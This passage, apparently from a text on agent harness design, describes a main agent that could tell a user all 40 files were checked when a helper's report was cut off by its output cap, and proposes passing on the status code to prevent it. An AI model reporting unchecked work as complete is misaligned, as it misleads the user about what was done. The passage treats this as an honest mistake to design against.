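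The same duty applies when the reader is another agent. Suppose a main agent gives eight helpers five files each, and one helper hits its output cap after writing that its first three files are clean. If the harness passes on only the text, the main agent may take it for a full report and tell the user that all 40 files have been checked. The harness could prevent this honest mistake by also passing on the status code.
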